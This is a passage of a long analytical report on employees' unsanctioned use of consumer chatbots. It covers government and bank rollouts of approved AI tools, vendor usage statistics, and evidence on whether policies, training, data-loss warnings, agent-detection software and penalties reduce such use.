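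None of these studies measured chatbot use in the same workforce before and after a block, on both private phones and work computers. The IRS had some of the data for such a test. It could probably have worked out from its logs how many people made the 531 attempts, then asked them what they did next, with a promise not to punish anyone.

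## What happens when institutions supply their own chatbots

Many institutions have bought or built a chatbot for their staff, either instead of blocking consumer chatbots or after blocking them. If staff turned to ChatGPT because they had nothing else, an approved tool should reduce the use of personal accounts. Institutions often announce how many people use the new tool, but they seldom report whether those people stopped using their personal accounts.

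### The Pentagon's path to GenAI.mil

The US armed services began with separate chatbots. The Air Force had NIPRGPT, which the Army barred from its networks. The Army's AI Integration Center began developing CamoGPT in 2024 to work with Army doctrine and training materials, and thousands of people used it every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*. In 2025 the Army added the Enterprise LLM Workspace, which offers more than 23 commercial models. An Army spokesperson said CamoGPT began as an experiment and caught on "in the absence of an enterprise AI platform solution".

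On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Staff computers showed a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link to a government website. It looked odd enough that a senior Army official and colleagues wondered whether hackers had sent it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. In a memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

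The Air Force soon announced that it would phase out NIPRGPT, and the Marine Corps began to move away from its older tools. The Coast Guard continued to improve its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, while also using GenAI.mil. The Army kept the Workspace for everyday use and returned CamoGPT to research.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million. He said they were using AI "every day", while DefenseScoop wrote in its headline only that they "use" it. The 1.5 million is probably a count of everyone who has ever logged in, which, unlike a count of daily users, does not fall when people lose interest. It is about 43% of the department's 3.5 million people (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*), and it would be surprising if so many opened a chatbot every day six months after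 the launch. By 31 August the department was reporting 1.7 million "users", which is 57% of the workforce of 3 million that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives, or 49% of Michael's 3.5 million.

Even an exact count of daily users would not show how much consumer chatbot use GenAI.mil replaced. The figure of 80,000 probably leaves out anyone who did official work on a personal account. Some of the 1.5 million will also have switched from NIPRGPT or another approved tool.

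To measure how much official chatbots have replaced personal accounts, the Pentagon would need logs of visits to those accounts and anonymous answers from the same staff about chatbot use on their own phones, both from before and after the launch. It can now get the earlier answers only by asking people to remember.

On 31 August the department announced that it was adding military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. Staff may enter controlled unclassified information into both, and OpenAI will not train its models on what they type into the military ChatGPT. Use of personal ChatGPT accounts should have fallen in the autumn if staff had kept them because they preferred ChatGPT to Gemini, but it should hardly have changed if they had kept them out of habit or to hide their work from a supervisor.

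Staff who prefer Claude cannot switch to an official version on GenAI.mil. In January 2026 DefenseScoop still expected Anthropic's models to join the platform, but the company fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and surveillance. In February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In late August a judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the additions to the platform announced days later did not include Claude.

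The evidence on the quality of the work comes from officials promoting the platform. Michael described a report to Congress that AI could help draft in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. Another official said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Neither said how anyone had checked the text. When Michael discussed the risks, he compared the rules for the chatbot to those for a web browser.

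### VA GPT and Copilot in veterans' hospitals

Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) similarly likened the department's chatbots to search engines, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published on 11 June 2026.

The VA gives staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT (which it built) and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information into both. A VA doctor can therefore paste a discharge letter into either one, which would be an unlawful disclosure with free ChatGPT. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. The department has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

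The VA had no way to measure how many clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at an app two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising, and 6 for other purposes. People share the prompts they are proud of, so the sample shows what some clinicians do with the tools but not how often. An online forum about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, which suggests wide interest, though some may only have read the posts.

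The VA was already applying strict safeguards to its Ambient AI Scribe, a tool then in a pilot that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. The department classed it as high-impact AI, which meant testing it before use, assessing its effects and monitoring it afterwards. A clinician could also get a draft note by pasting a transcript of the visit into VA GPT, but the department had not classed VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact and required none of these steps for them.

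The inspectors called the comparison with search engines flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text. A doctor who follows a search result can see who wrote the page, but if the doctor copies a chatbot's draft into a patient's record, colleagues will read it as the doctor's own writing.

One VA leader defended the approach by citing White House instructions to cut bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of part of memorandum M-25-21, but the memorandum also requires safeguards for high-impact uses. Approving every prompt a clinician might type would be impractical. The inspectors suggested the more manageable step of refining common prompts and testing how often they produce errors.

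They cited a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues of a language model that wrote clinical notes. The model had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If the rate is per sentence, nearly one in five 30-sentence notes would contain at least one major hallucination before the doctor checked it. The model also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. Doctors may find omissions harder to spot because nothing in the note looks wrong. The study tested a different system from the VA's, and the VA had not measured these rates for its own.

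The VA could not trace errors after the fact either. Patient records do not label notes written by a chatbot. Inspectors searched the department's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mentions of AI. This does not show that AI caused no errors, because the form had no category for it. Someone reporting a missed diagnosis would probably file it as a missed diagnosis, even if a chatbot's summary had left out the decisive symptom. In 2025 the department's patient safety centre had asked for AI to be added to the causes that staff could select, but it had not received a decision.

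The centre had also played no part in introducing the chatbots. The VA Office of Inspector General raised this in January 2026 in an early warning memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The VA then gave the centre a seat on the group that assesses AI. The centre now plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and run a campaign encouraging staff to report problems.

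In its reply to the final review, the department agreed to consider whether the Scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chatbots, and to include AI in its patient safety programmes. It agreed only "in principle" to define which clinical uses are allowed, though it promised guidance on testing, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. It set a target of April 2027 for all three.

VA clinicians may enter patient data into the approved chatbots, but the inspectors concluded that the department had supplied these tools without oversight or safeguards, which created risks for patients. The review does not describe any patient harmed by a chatbot's error, and the inspectors did not examine whether VA staff still used consumer chatbots. The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals.

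### Two banks and a civil service

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT and about eighteen months later gave them a replacement built on OpenAI's technology, according to OODA Loop's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI*. The replacement, LLM Suite, opened in summer 2024. More than 60,000 employees had it at first, NBC DFW reported, and within eight months it had 200,000 "onboarded" users, according to JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025). AI News wrote that 200,000 employees were using the platform daily, but "onboarded" means only that a user has set up access. The same confusion occurred at the Pentagon.

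JPMorgan said in its announcement that employee demand helped to drive the growth, but it did not mention consumer chatbots. The bank could probably find out whether LLM Suite replaced them, since it restricted ChatGPT well before it offered an alternative. If blocked attempts to open ChatGPT fell after summer 2024, that would suggest staff had wanted a chatbot and were satisfied with the bank's, although attempts also fall when people learn that a site is blocked. On a July 2026 earnings call, the bank said it was advising workers to think twice about their AI use, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). Employees who feel discouraged from using the approved tool might do without a chatbot or return to a personal account.

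The Spanish bank BBVA bought ChatGPT Enterprise and says it finished its risk, legal and data protection reviews in two months because senior managers took part. Computer Weekly's *BBVA creates ChatGPT Store and expands use of the GenAI tool* reports that 80% of staff with access used the tool every day when the bank was extending it to 11,000 staff. OpenAI reported 83%, but for weekly use. A later OpenAI customer story reports 100,000 BBVA employees on ChatGPT Enterprise, with more than 70% active each week.

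Weekly use probably fell because the first licences went to the keenest staff. Seven in ten employees using an optional tool every week is still a good result for the bank. OpenAI, which sells the product, lists "Turn shadow AI into safe AI" among the lessons from BBVA, but doesn't say how many staff used personal accounts before or after the rollout.

Singapore has one of the best-organised AI programmes of any civil service. Its central agencies, including the technology agency GovTech, give public servants shared platforms, approved tools and guidance. In a survey for Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, 73% of respondents in Singapore were clear about what they could and could not use AI for, and 79% understood which data they could share. The published results do not show how many people use the approved tools or whether they have stopped using personal accounts.

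### Where the 64% figure comes from

The same survey is the source of a widely repeated claim about what happens when governments do not supply tools. Public First, a research company, found that in "low-enablement environments" 64% of workers enthusiastic about AI used personal logins, and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. According to its *Methodology*, it surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries, about 300 in each, in November and December 2025. It recruited them through online panels of volunteers who receive a small payment.

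The 64% covers only enthusiasts with poor access to AI tools, who may be a small group and are the people most likely to look for a chatbot elsewhere. Public First does not publish the equivalent figure for enthusiasts with good access. If it were 55%, supplying tools would seem to make little difference, but if it were 15%, the case for supplying them would be strong.

Public First's measure of enablement covers approved tools and technical support, but also whether people "use workplace tools rather than personal or shadow systems". Relying on a personal login therefore probably lowers a person's score in itself, so the finding that people with low scores use personal logins would be partly true by definition.

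The summary of *Shadow AI Crisis*, an article by Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, misstates the finding. It claims that 64% of public servants use personal logins "in agencies that haven't provided approved AI tools", which drops the word "enthusiastic" and treats a low score as the absence of any tool. The article gives the finding correctly further down, but someone who read only the summary would think the problem was larger than the survey found.

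Google sponsored the index and sells AI tools to governments. Public First's advice to governments includes giving staff rapid access to AI, buying cloud services and working with "trusted" technology providers. The advice may be sound, but Google, which also sells cloud services, would welcome it whatever the survey had found.

Of US public servants who used AI at work, 89% had tools through their organisation. But Public First includes "publicly available tools" in that figure, so some of these people may only have permission to use a consumer chatbot. According to Kiteworks, only 32% of the American respondents had enterprise-grade tools.

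Access was lower in an EY survey cited in Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks*, in which 72% of federal respondents and 59% of state and local respondents said their agency had made an AI tool available. Forrester, a technology advisory firm, says that unsanctioned use continues even where such tools exist, but gives no figure. BlackFog's finding that a third of staff used the free version of an approved tool is better evidence of this.

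Forrester also describes chatbots that are hard to class as approved or unapproved. A subscription costs $20 or $30 a month, far below the amount at which many US state governments begin to scrutinise a purchase, so a director can buy accounts for a small team without the central IT department knowing. The staff would reasonably think their employer had supplied the chatbot, although nobody had reviewed its security or terms.

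### What happened to personal accounts

Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and controlling web traffic, has the closest thing to before-and-after data. Its software runs on customers' networks and devices and can distinguish a personal ChatGPT account from one the employer manages. Netskope reports the share of AI users on each kind of account at the start and end of a year, with separate figures for its financial and health care customers.

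| Netskope's customers | Period | On a personal account | On a managed account | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | October 2024 to October 2025 | 78% to 47% | 25% to 62% | 4% to 9% |
| Finance | February 2025 to February 2026 | 76% to 36% | 33% to 79% | 9% to 15% |
| Health care | December 2024 to December 2025 | 87% to 42% | 17% to 66% | 5% to 10% |

The dates for all sectors come from SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026). The health care row is adjusted to match the others. Netskope's figures for that sector go from 82% to 32% for personal accounts and from 12% to 56% for managed ones. Adding the share of people who used both brings the total to about 100%, so the personal and managed figures each seem to exclude those people. The table includes them in both. Healthcare Digital's *Netskope Threat Labs* reports 43% on personal accounts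 from the same data, which fits the adjusted figure.

The share of users on personal accounts roughly halved in finance and health care within a year. But Netskope also reports that the number of people using AI apps tripled over the year in the average organisation. If the two averages can be combined, an employer that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have had 300 users a year later, with 141 (47%) on personal accounts. The number of people on personal accounts would have risen by about 80% while their share fell.

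The figures do not show that anyone switched from a personal account to a managed one. All 78 of the original users could have stayed on personal accounts while most of the newcomers started on managed ones, and the share would still have dropped to 47%. Some people surely did switch, especially where employers blocked personal accounts when they bought licences. Netskope could probably settle this by tracking the same users from month to month and publishing how many gave up a personal account after receiving a managed one.

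Netskope treats the growing group of people who use both personal and managed accounts as a sign that official tools still lack convenience or features. But the group has grown partly because many more people now have managed accounts. In finance, the proportion of managed-account users who also had a personal account fell from 27% (9 of every 33) at the start to 19% (15 of every 79) at the end. In health care it fell from about 29% to 15%, and across all sectors it stayed at around 15%. For companies in Europe, Netskope figures in Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* imply a fall from 25% to 21%.

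Between one in seven and one in five staff with an official account also use a personal one on a device or network their employer monitors, even though they already have an approved tool. The true share of official account holders who do some of their work on a personal account could be higher, because Netskope's data does not cover private phones, or lower, because some may not use the personal account for work.

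Netskope's customers are organisations that pay to control their staff's web traffic, and employers without such software may have seen a smaller shift. The company profits from worry about unsanctioned AI, so its report of falling personal use is more believable than a report of rising use would be. It is more pessimistic in its sales material. In *An AI Reality Check*, the company says that officially managed tools are "almost never the majority" of those in use, and that staff at the average enterprise use 60 AI apps a week. Its annual report puts the average at 8. The two figures probably count different things, and most of the apps in use can be unmanaged even if most people use the managed ones.

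Akamai, another security company, reports that 47% of AI conversations at work run through personal accounts. Netskope's 47% is a share of people, so the two figures measure different things. If people who use personal accounts chat more than others, far fewer than 47% of staff could account for those conversations.

### The case for faster review

If staff use consumer chatbots because official tools arrive too late, hospitals should review tools faster. Rader and Brownstein, of Boston Children's Hospital, argue that hospitals should watch which tools clinicians choose and bring those into a secure setting. They compare clinicians' use of unsanctioned tools to off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe a drug for an unapproved use because they think newer evidence supports it.

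Their commentary of October 2026 adds a condition. They set the speed of a hospital's response against its investment in trust, by which they mean open procedures, proper regulatory approval, and consulting patients and clinicians:

| | Little investment in trust | Much investment in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Doctors quietly use unauthorised tools, and the risks build up unseen | The process is sound but too slow, so workarounds continue |
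| Fast response | Tools reach patients quickly, with a risk of public backlash | Doctors get approved tools that meet their needs, and unauthorised ones lose their appeal |

The English health service's Palantir data platform has faced a backlash. The health service credits it with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres and a 15% cut in discharge delays, but in July 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government prepare to drop it in February 2027, when the contract allows. A hospital that approved a chatbot hastily could likewise lose a useful tool after one well-publicised failure, and its doctors might then go back to their personal accounts.

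The last box in the table is a prediction, and Rader and Brownstein do not cite a hospital where it has come true. Netskope's health care figures are consistent with it, since personal accounts became less common as managed ones spread, but they have the weaknesses already described. The VA is a useful test of the other half of the argument. It supplied chatbots quickly and staff took to them, but it left out the patient safety centre, which had asked to be involved. A hospital could avoid that mistake without consulting the public.

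The law also limits how quickly institutions can approve chatbots. A bank can finish its own review in two months, as BBVA did, but a European hospital cannot hurry the conformity assessment that medical device law requires for diagnostic software. By August 2027 every EU country must run a regulatory sandbox, where developers test high-risk AI under official supervision. The United States has no federal equivalent. A hospital could still approve a chatbot for rewording letters within weeks and consider diagnostic use later, as long as it told staff clearly which uses were allowed.

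Rader and Brownstein concede that even well-resourced hospitals struggle to keep up with new tools. The number of AI apps that Netskope tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, so no hospital could review them all. If its staff use about eight, as in Netskope's average organisation, a hospital would need to review only those. If it knew which eight they were, it could start by reviewing the one that most of its doctors already use.

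## Whether rules, training, warnings and monitoring change behaviour

A hospital that supplies a good chatbot still has to persuade its doctors to keep patient letters out of their personal accounts. Employers mostly try to do this with written rules, training, on-screen warnings, monitoring and penalties. No trial of any of these seems to have measured unsanctioned chatbot use on both work computers and private phones. The best evidence concerns other things employees should not do, such as clicking on fraudulent emails or opening the records of patients they are not treating.

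### Written rules

A rule can change what employees do only if they know it exists, can tell that it covers the task, and are willing to follow it. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, surveyed 1,136 practising American nurses to examine whether those who know of a policy use AI differently from those who don't. The survey ran in June and early July 2026 through a commercial panel that pays its respondents. About two-thirds of the nurses (65.3%) had used generative AI for work in the past year. Asked whether their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, 47% said yes, 32.5% said no and 20.5% did not know.

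Carter then estimated how each workplace condition related to AI use among nurses who were alike in role, setting, experience and other respects. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a nurse with a 50% chance of using AI has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.42 would raise those odds to 1.42, a 59% chance. A ratio below 1 means less use. The brackets give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and if the range includes 1, there may be no difference.

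| Condition | Compared with | Any work use in the past year | More frequent clinical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace has a policy | No policy | 0.72 (0.49–1.07) | 0.97 (0.73–1.28) |
| Nurse doesn't know if there is a policy | No policy | 0.62 (0.42–0.92) | 0.65 (0.47–0.90) |
| Untrained, wants training | Trained | 0.62 (0.40–0.94) | 0.94 (0.68–1.29) |
| Untrained, doesn't want training | Trained | 0.16 (0.09–0.26) | 0.24 (0.15–0.36) |
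| Supervisor support | One point less on a five-point scale | 1.42 (1.17–1.72) | 2.05 (1.75–2.40) |
| Organisational support | One point less on a five-point scale | 1.43 (1.18–1.72) | 1.60 (1.37–1.87) |

Nurses who reported a policy used AI about as much as those who reported none. Nurses who were unsure whether a policy existed used it less, perhaps because people who don't use chatbots have no reason to look up the rules. Nurses who had a supervisor's support used AI much more, and those who weren't interested in training used it much less.

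None of this shows that a policy, a course or a supportive boss changed what anyone did. Carter points out that a nurse who already uses ChatGPT every day is more likely to sign up for a course on it, to have read the policy and to have noticed what the supervisor thinks. A hospital that buys a chatbot also tends to write a policy, run courses and encourage managers to support its use at about the same time, so the purchase could explain all the links.

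The policy result also depends heavily on which factors Carter adjusted for. Nurses with a policy had 1.95 times the odds of using AI before Carter adjusted for anything else, and 0.72 times the odds afterwards. Hospitals with policies probably train and support their staff more, so the raw figure partly reflects that training and support. But if a policy works by prompting a hospital to offer training, adjusting for training removes part of the policy's effect.

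Carter asked about use of any generative AI, approved or not. A nurse who follows the rules on the hospital's own chatbot would give the same answer as one who pastes a patient's history into free ChatGPT. The higher use under supportive supervisors could therefore be approved, unsanctioned or both. The answers are self-reported, and some are doubtful. Forty nurses said they had not used AI for work in the past year but also said they used it for clinical tasks at least weekly. Carter attributes this to the second question having no time limit, though careless answering seems at least as likely.

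### Training

Researchers have tested security training much more rigorously than chatbot rules. The largest recent trial in a hospital, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. The system's security team sent them fake phishing emails in eight months of 2023 and recorded who clicked.

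The hospital randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, those who clicked on a fake link saw a training page with either static advice or an interactive exercise, and the content was either general or tailored to the email that had fooled them. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Because the groups were assigned at random, any lasting difference between them should come from the training.

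The trained groups clicked on about 17 fewer of every thousand emails. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a fake warning about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a fake notice of a change to the holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all staff clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one and gave up, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish. Some earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits, perhaps because their volunteers spent many minutes on the material.

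The hospital also required every employee to take an annual online security course. Staff who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. Ho and colleagues could not compare them with people who had never taken the course, so the first course may have had a lasting benefit. Earlier research suggests otherwise, since scores on security quizzes typically fall back to their old level within about five months.

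The trial measured what staff did rather than what they said they would do. But a phishing email tests whether people notice a trick, whereas a clerk who pastes a letter into ChatGPT does so on purpose. Training might work better for chatbot use than for phishing if the clerk doesn't know the rule, because one sentence could correct that, and worse if the clerk knows the rule but is short of time. Either way, a hospital that puts its chatbot rules on a web page should expect many staff to close the page without reading it.

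### Warnings when staff paste

A warning can reach employees just as they are about to break a rule, so they don't have to remember their training. The warning depends on data loss prevention software recognising sensitive text.

The software first needs to read the text. It can run on the employee's computer and inspect a paste before the browser encrypts it, or on network equipment that decrypts the traffic, checks it and encrypts it again. It then looks for signs of sensitive content:

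- **Patterns.** A US Social Security number has nine digits in a fixed arrangement. The last digit of a payment card number follows from the others, so the software can dismiss most random strings of 16 digits.
- **Words and markings.** The employer can list phrases such as "controlled unclassified information" or the code name of a project.
- **Fingerprints.** The employer registers confidential documents, and the software computes a code from each passage. If pasted text produces the same code, it probably came from one of those documents.
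- **Classifiers.** A model trained on examples estimates whether unfamiliar text resembles a medical note, a contract or source code.

A rule then combines the result with the destination, the amount of data and sometimes the employee's job. An employee might be able to paste a paragraph into the hospital's own chatbot without a warning, but get one when pasting the same paragraph into a personal account. Finally, the software logs the event, asks the employee to reconsider or blocks the paste. Palo Alto Networks, which sells such software, says in its release notes, *June 2024* (2024), that its product can notify staff when it has blocked an upload or post.

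If a clerk pasted into a chatbot a discharge letter about a local politician's wife who fell at the opening of a library, monitoring software would probably catch her name, date of birth and record number. If the clerk deleted those, the software might let the rest through, although many local people could still identify her. It also flags harmless text, such as an order number that looks like a telephone number, and staff who see many false warnings may learn to click past them.

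Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), an industry survey, describes data loss prevention as widely deployed but finds that many programmes struggle to keep sensitive data inside the organisation. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that the average customer of Netskope, which sells this software, records 223 cases a month of staff sending sensitive data to AI apps, more than twice the number a year earlier. But Netskope also reports that the number of people using AI apps tripled over the year, so the average user may have triggered fewer cases.

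### Whether warnings work

In 2018 the monitoring system at a large American academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff for looking at patient records without a work reason. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the incident to say that it had identified the access and that such access violates privacy. It sent nothing to the other 225. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, report that over the seven-month trial 4 of the warned staff (2%) accessed records without a work reason again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

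The trial measured real behaviour from the records system's logs, and the 38-point gap is far too large to be chance. There are some reasons for caution. The trial is nonrandomised according to its title, but according to the text the centre chose at random whom to warn. The description of the statistics includes a reference to hospitals' Medicaid costs, evidently from another study, though readers can check the main result from the counts. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

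The result probably overstates how much a warning email would reduce unsanctioned chatbot use. Staff can open a patient's record only through the hospital's own system, which logs every visit, so a warned employee had no other way to look, whereas a warned ChatGPT user can switch to a phone. The snoopers also gained little from looking again. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat incidents involved the same patient as the first, which suggests curiosity about a particular person. A doctor who saves half an hour a day with ChatGPT would lose more by stopping. The email also arrived after the first violation, by which time a pasted letter would already be on the chatbot company's servers.

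In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a warning that appears before a message is sent. They built a copy of the ChatGPT interface and added a panel that opened when someone tried to send a message containing names, email or home addresses, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers or dates of birth. The panel highlighted each item and offered to remove it, replace it with an invented one or make it less specific, for example by reducing a date of birth to the year. The user could also send the message unchanged.

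Without the panel, participants concentrated on the task and gave little thought to privacy. With it, they took more steps to protect the information, including some the panel had not suggested. But the participants were ten computer science students working with made-up data. All of them used the version without the panel first, so some may have been more careful the second time because they had guessed what interested the researchers. The panel could also recognise every listed item in the test documents, and no product could guarantee that with real documents.

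In a 2024 press release, the security vendor Netskope said that 57% of users changed what they were doing after a real-time warning. The figure is based on actions the software recorded across many workplaces, but the release does not describe a comparison group that saw no warning, so it is unclear how many would have stopped anyway. It also doesn't explain what counts as a change. The 57% could include people who removed a patient's name, switched to the approved chatbot, or gave up and used a phone.

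*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings on people's own use of ChatGPT and Claude. The warnings focused more on risks in the conversation, such as answers that might need checking, than on confidential text. Every participant first had a period without warnings and then saw them for about a week, so the test could not separate their effect from other changes over time or show whether people soon stopped noticing them. The researchers recommend limiting redundant warnings and letting users control how often they appear. They also note a privacy risk, because their tool sent parts of the conversation to another AI model for analysis. An employer that did the same with an outside provider would be sharing confidential text with one more company.

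### Monitoring staff computers

Monitoring can change behaviour because the employer learns who uses which tools and speaks to them, or because staff hold back when they know they are monitored. Both depend on the software detecting the use. *Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November 2026, tests how well a program can find unsanctioned AI agents on Windows computers.

The researchers sort agents into nine classes, including programming assistants, desktop applications, AI browsers, models that run entirely on the laptop and scripts that employees write themselves. They also list six places where an agent may leave evidence: the program's identity, what it is doing, what it connects to, what someone has installed, its settings, and the computer's record of past activity. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, left evidence in all six on the test laptop. A short home-made script that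 did much the same job left evidence in only two, by connecting to an AI company and running commands.

That makes home-made agents easy to confuse with ordinary software, which also connects to the internet and runs commands. The researchers therefore built harmless "twins", the same scripts connected to services unrelated to AI. They ran 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, including three twins, five times each, and compared their detector with simpler methods. The counts below are for the majority of the five runs.

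| Method | Agents caught, out of 12 | Harmless programs wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Flag scripts that connect to the internet and run commands | 9 | 4 |
| Flag any program that does both | 10 | 4 |
| The researchers' detector | 12 | 0 |

The detector did better because it also checks whether the service at the other end is an AI service. Its perfect score came from a test of only 12 agents, so the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and two of the agents escaped in two of the five runs. The researchers had also corrected the detector after earlier versions made mistakes on the same test. Each scan came within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence is freshest, whereas in normal use the detector scans once an hour. When the researchers scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked on and off, they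 found it 15 times. In a separate set of harder cases, the detector missed all three agents, including one that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan.

The detector would miss the hospital clerk's chatbot use, because it looks for agents that run as programs on the computer and leaves chatbots in a web browser to network tools.

When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it doesn't block it but shows the employee a notice about the AI policy and the approved alternatives, which the employee must acknowledge. The researchers argue that most people with unapproved agents mean well and that blocking pushes use onto personal devices. They have not tested how the notice affects behaviour. They propose first running the detector silently for a few weeks in a real organisation, which would show how common such agents are and provide a baseline for testing the notice.

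### The British government's advice

On 7 September 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, published guidance advising organisations to aim to reduce unsanctioned AI use rather than eliminate it. *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, as saying that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He said they should talk openly with staff about the tools they want and set clear limits on secure use.

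The headline of ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* misleadingly describes the NCSC's advice as a call for a "crackdown". The article quotes the agency as not recommending that people stop using AI. The advice closely follows the agency's earlier position on unapproved technology in general. Simon B (2023), an NCSC researcher, wrote in *Spotlight on shadow IT* that technical controls are only part of the solution and that organisations should find out what their staff need.

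To show the scale of the problem, the NCSC cited Microsoft's finding that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved AI tools at work. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* also reports that 51% use them every week. Microsoft sells an approved alternative to these tools, and the 71% would include someone who tried ChatGPT at work once.

The NCSC's advice makes sense if staff use ChatGPT because nobody has asked what they need. Its success would be hard to measure, though, because staff who feel able to speak openly will admit to more unsanctioned use. If an agency followed the advice and repeated its staff survey a year later, reported use could rise even if actual use had fallen.

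### What monitoring costs staff

The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* records the names of tools and never reads documents or prompts. But an hourly record of which tool is active still shows, over time, when a person works with an agent. Data loss prevention is more intrusive because it has to inspect the text. An employee who asks ChatGPT about a medical problem at lunch may set off an alert that a colleague in the security team reads.

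European law limits this kind of monitoring. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis, must collect no more data than it needs, and must tell staff about the monitoring. The researchers expect that monitoring every laptop every hour would usually require a formal assessment of the risks to employees. Consent is a poor legal basis because staff can hardly refuse their employer. Private companies such as banks can usually rely on their legitimate interest in security, but public authorities such as ministries cannot do so when performing their public tasks. In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor them, and the data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

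These duties may make monitoring less useful for counting unsanctioned use, because staff who know about it can switch to their phones. They don't necessarily make it less useful for changing behaviour, since employees can only respond to monitoring they know about.

### Penalties

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey of staff at one medical centre in Taiwan about their intention to follow the rules on patient records. The more staff believed that the hospital monitored their computers, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intentions. A penalty should deter people more when they think they are likely to be caught, but people who feel watched may already intend to comply, leaving little for a penalty to add. The survey covered volunteers at a single hospital and measured only intentions, and people who intend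 to follow a rule often break it when they are busy.

The American trial of warning emails, which measured actual behaviour, supports the same conclusion. The medical centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, yet almost all the warned staff stopped. They probably expected trouble, so the trial shows that a credible sign of detection can work before anyone has been penalised, but not that penalties are unnecessary. Ho and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues, in which employees who received only emails about the consequences of failing future tests did as well as those who received training.

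Firms rather than individuals have received the largest penalties for unapproved tools. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for failing to keep business messages that staff, including supervisors, had sent from private apps. In September 2022 it announced penalties totalling more than $1.1 billion against 16 other Wall Street firms.

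A fine of this size gives a firm a strong reason to supply a messaging app that keeps records and to discipline staff who avoid it, but it does not show that staff stopped using private apps. Regulators often punish conduct several years after it happened, so fines in later years do not show that it continued, and a fall in fines could mean that regulators had turned to other matters. There seems to be no public count of such messages before and after the fines, and a firm could not easily produce one because the messages were on phones it did not control.

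The same difficulty limits penalties for personal chatbot use. The IRS can dismiss staff who break its AI rules, but an employee on a private phone may see almost no chance of being caught, however severe the punishment. Penalties may also make leaks harder to investigate, because an employee who fears dismissal has less reason to report having pasted the wrong file. Employers also know little about how rule-breakers see themselves. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment on how employees under pressure justify breaking AI rules, and whether they feel both proud and guilty afterwards, but does not yet report results.

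### A simple test

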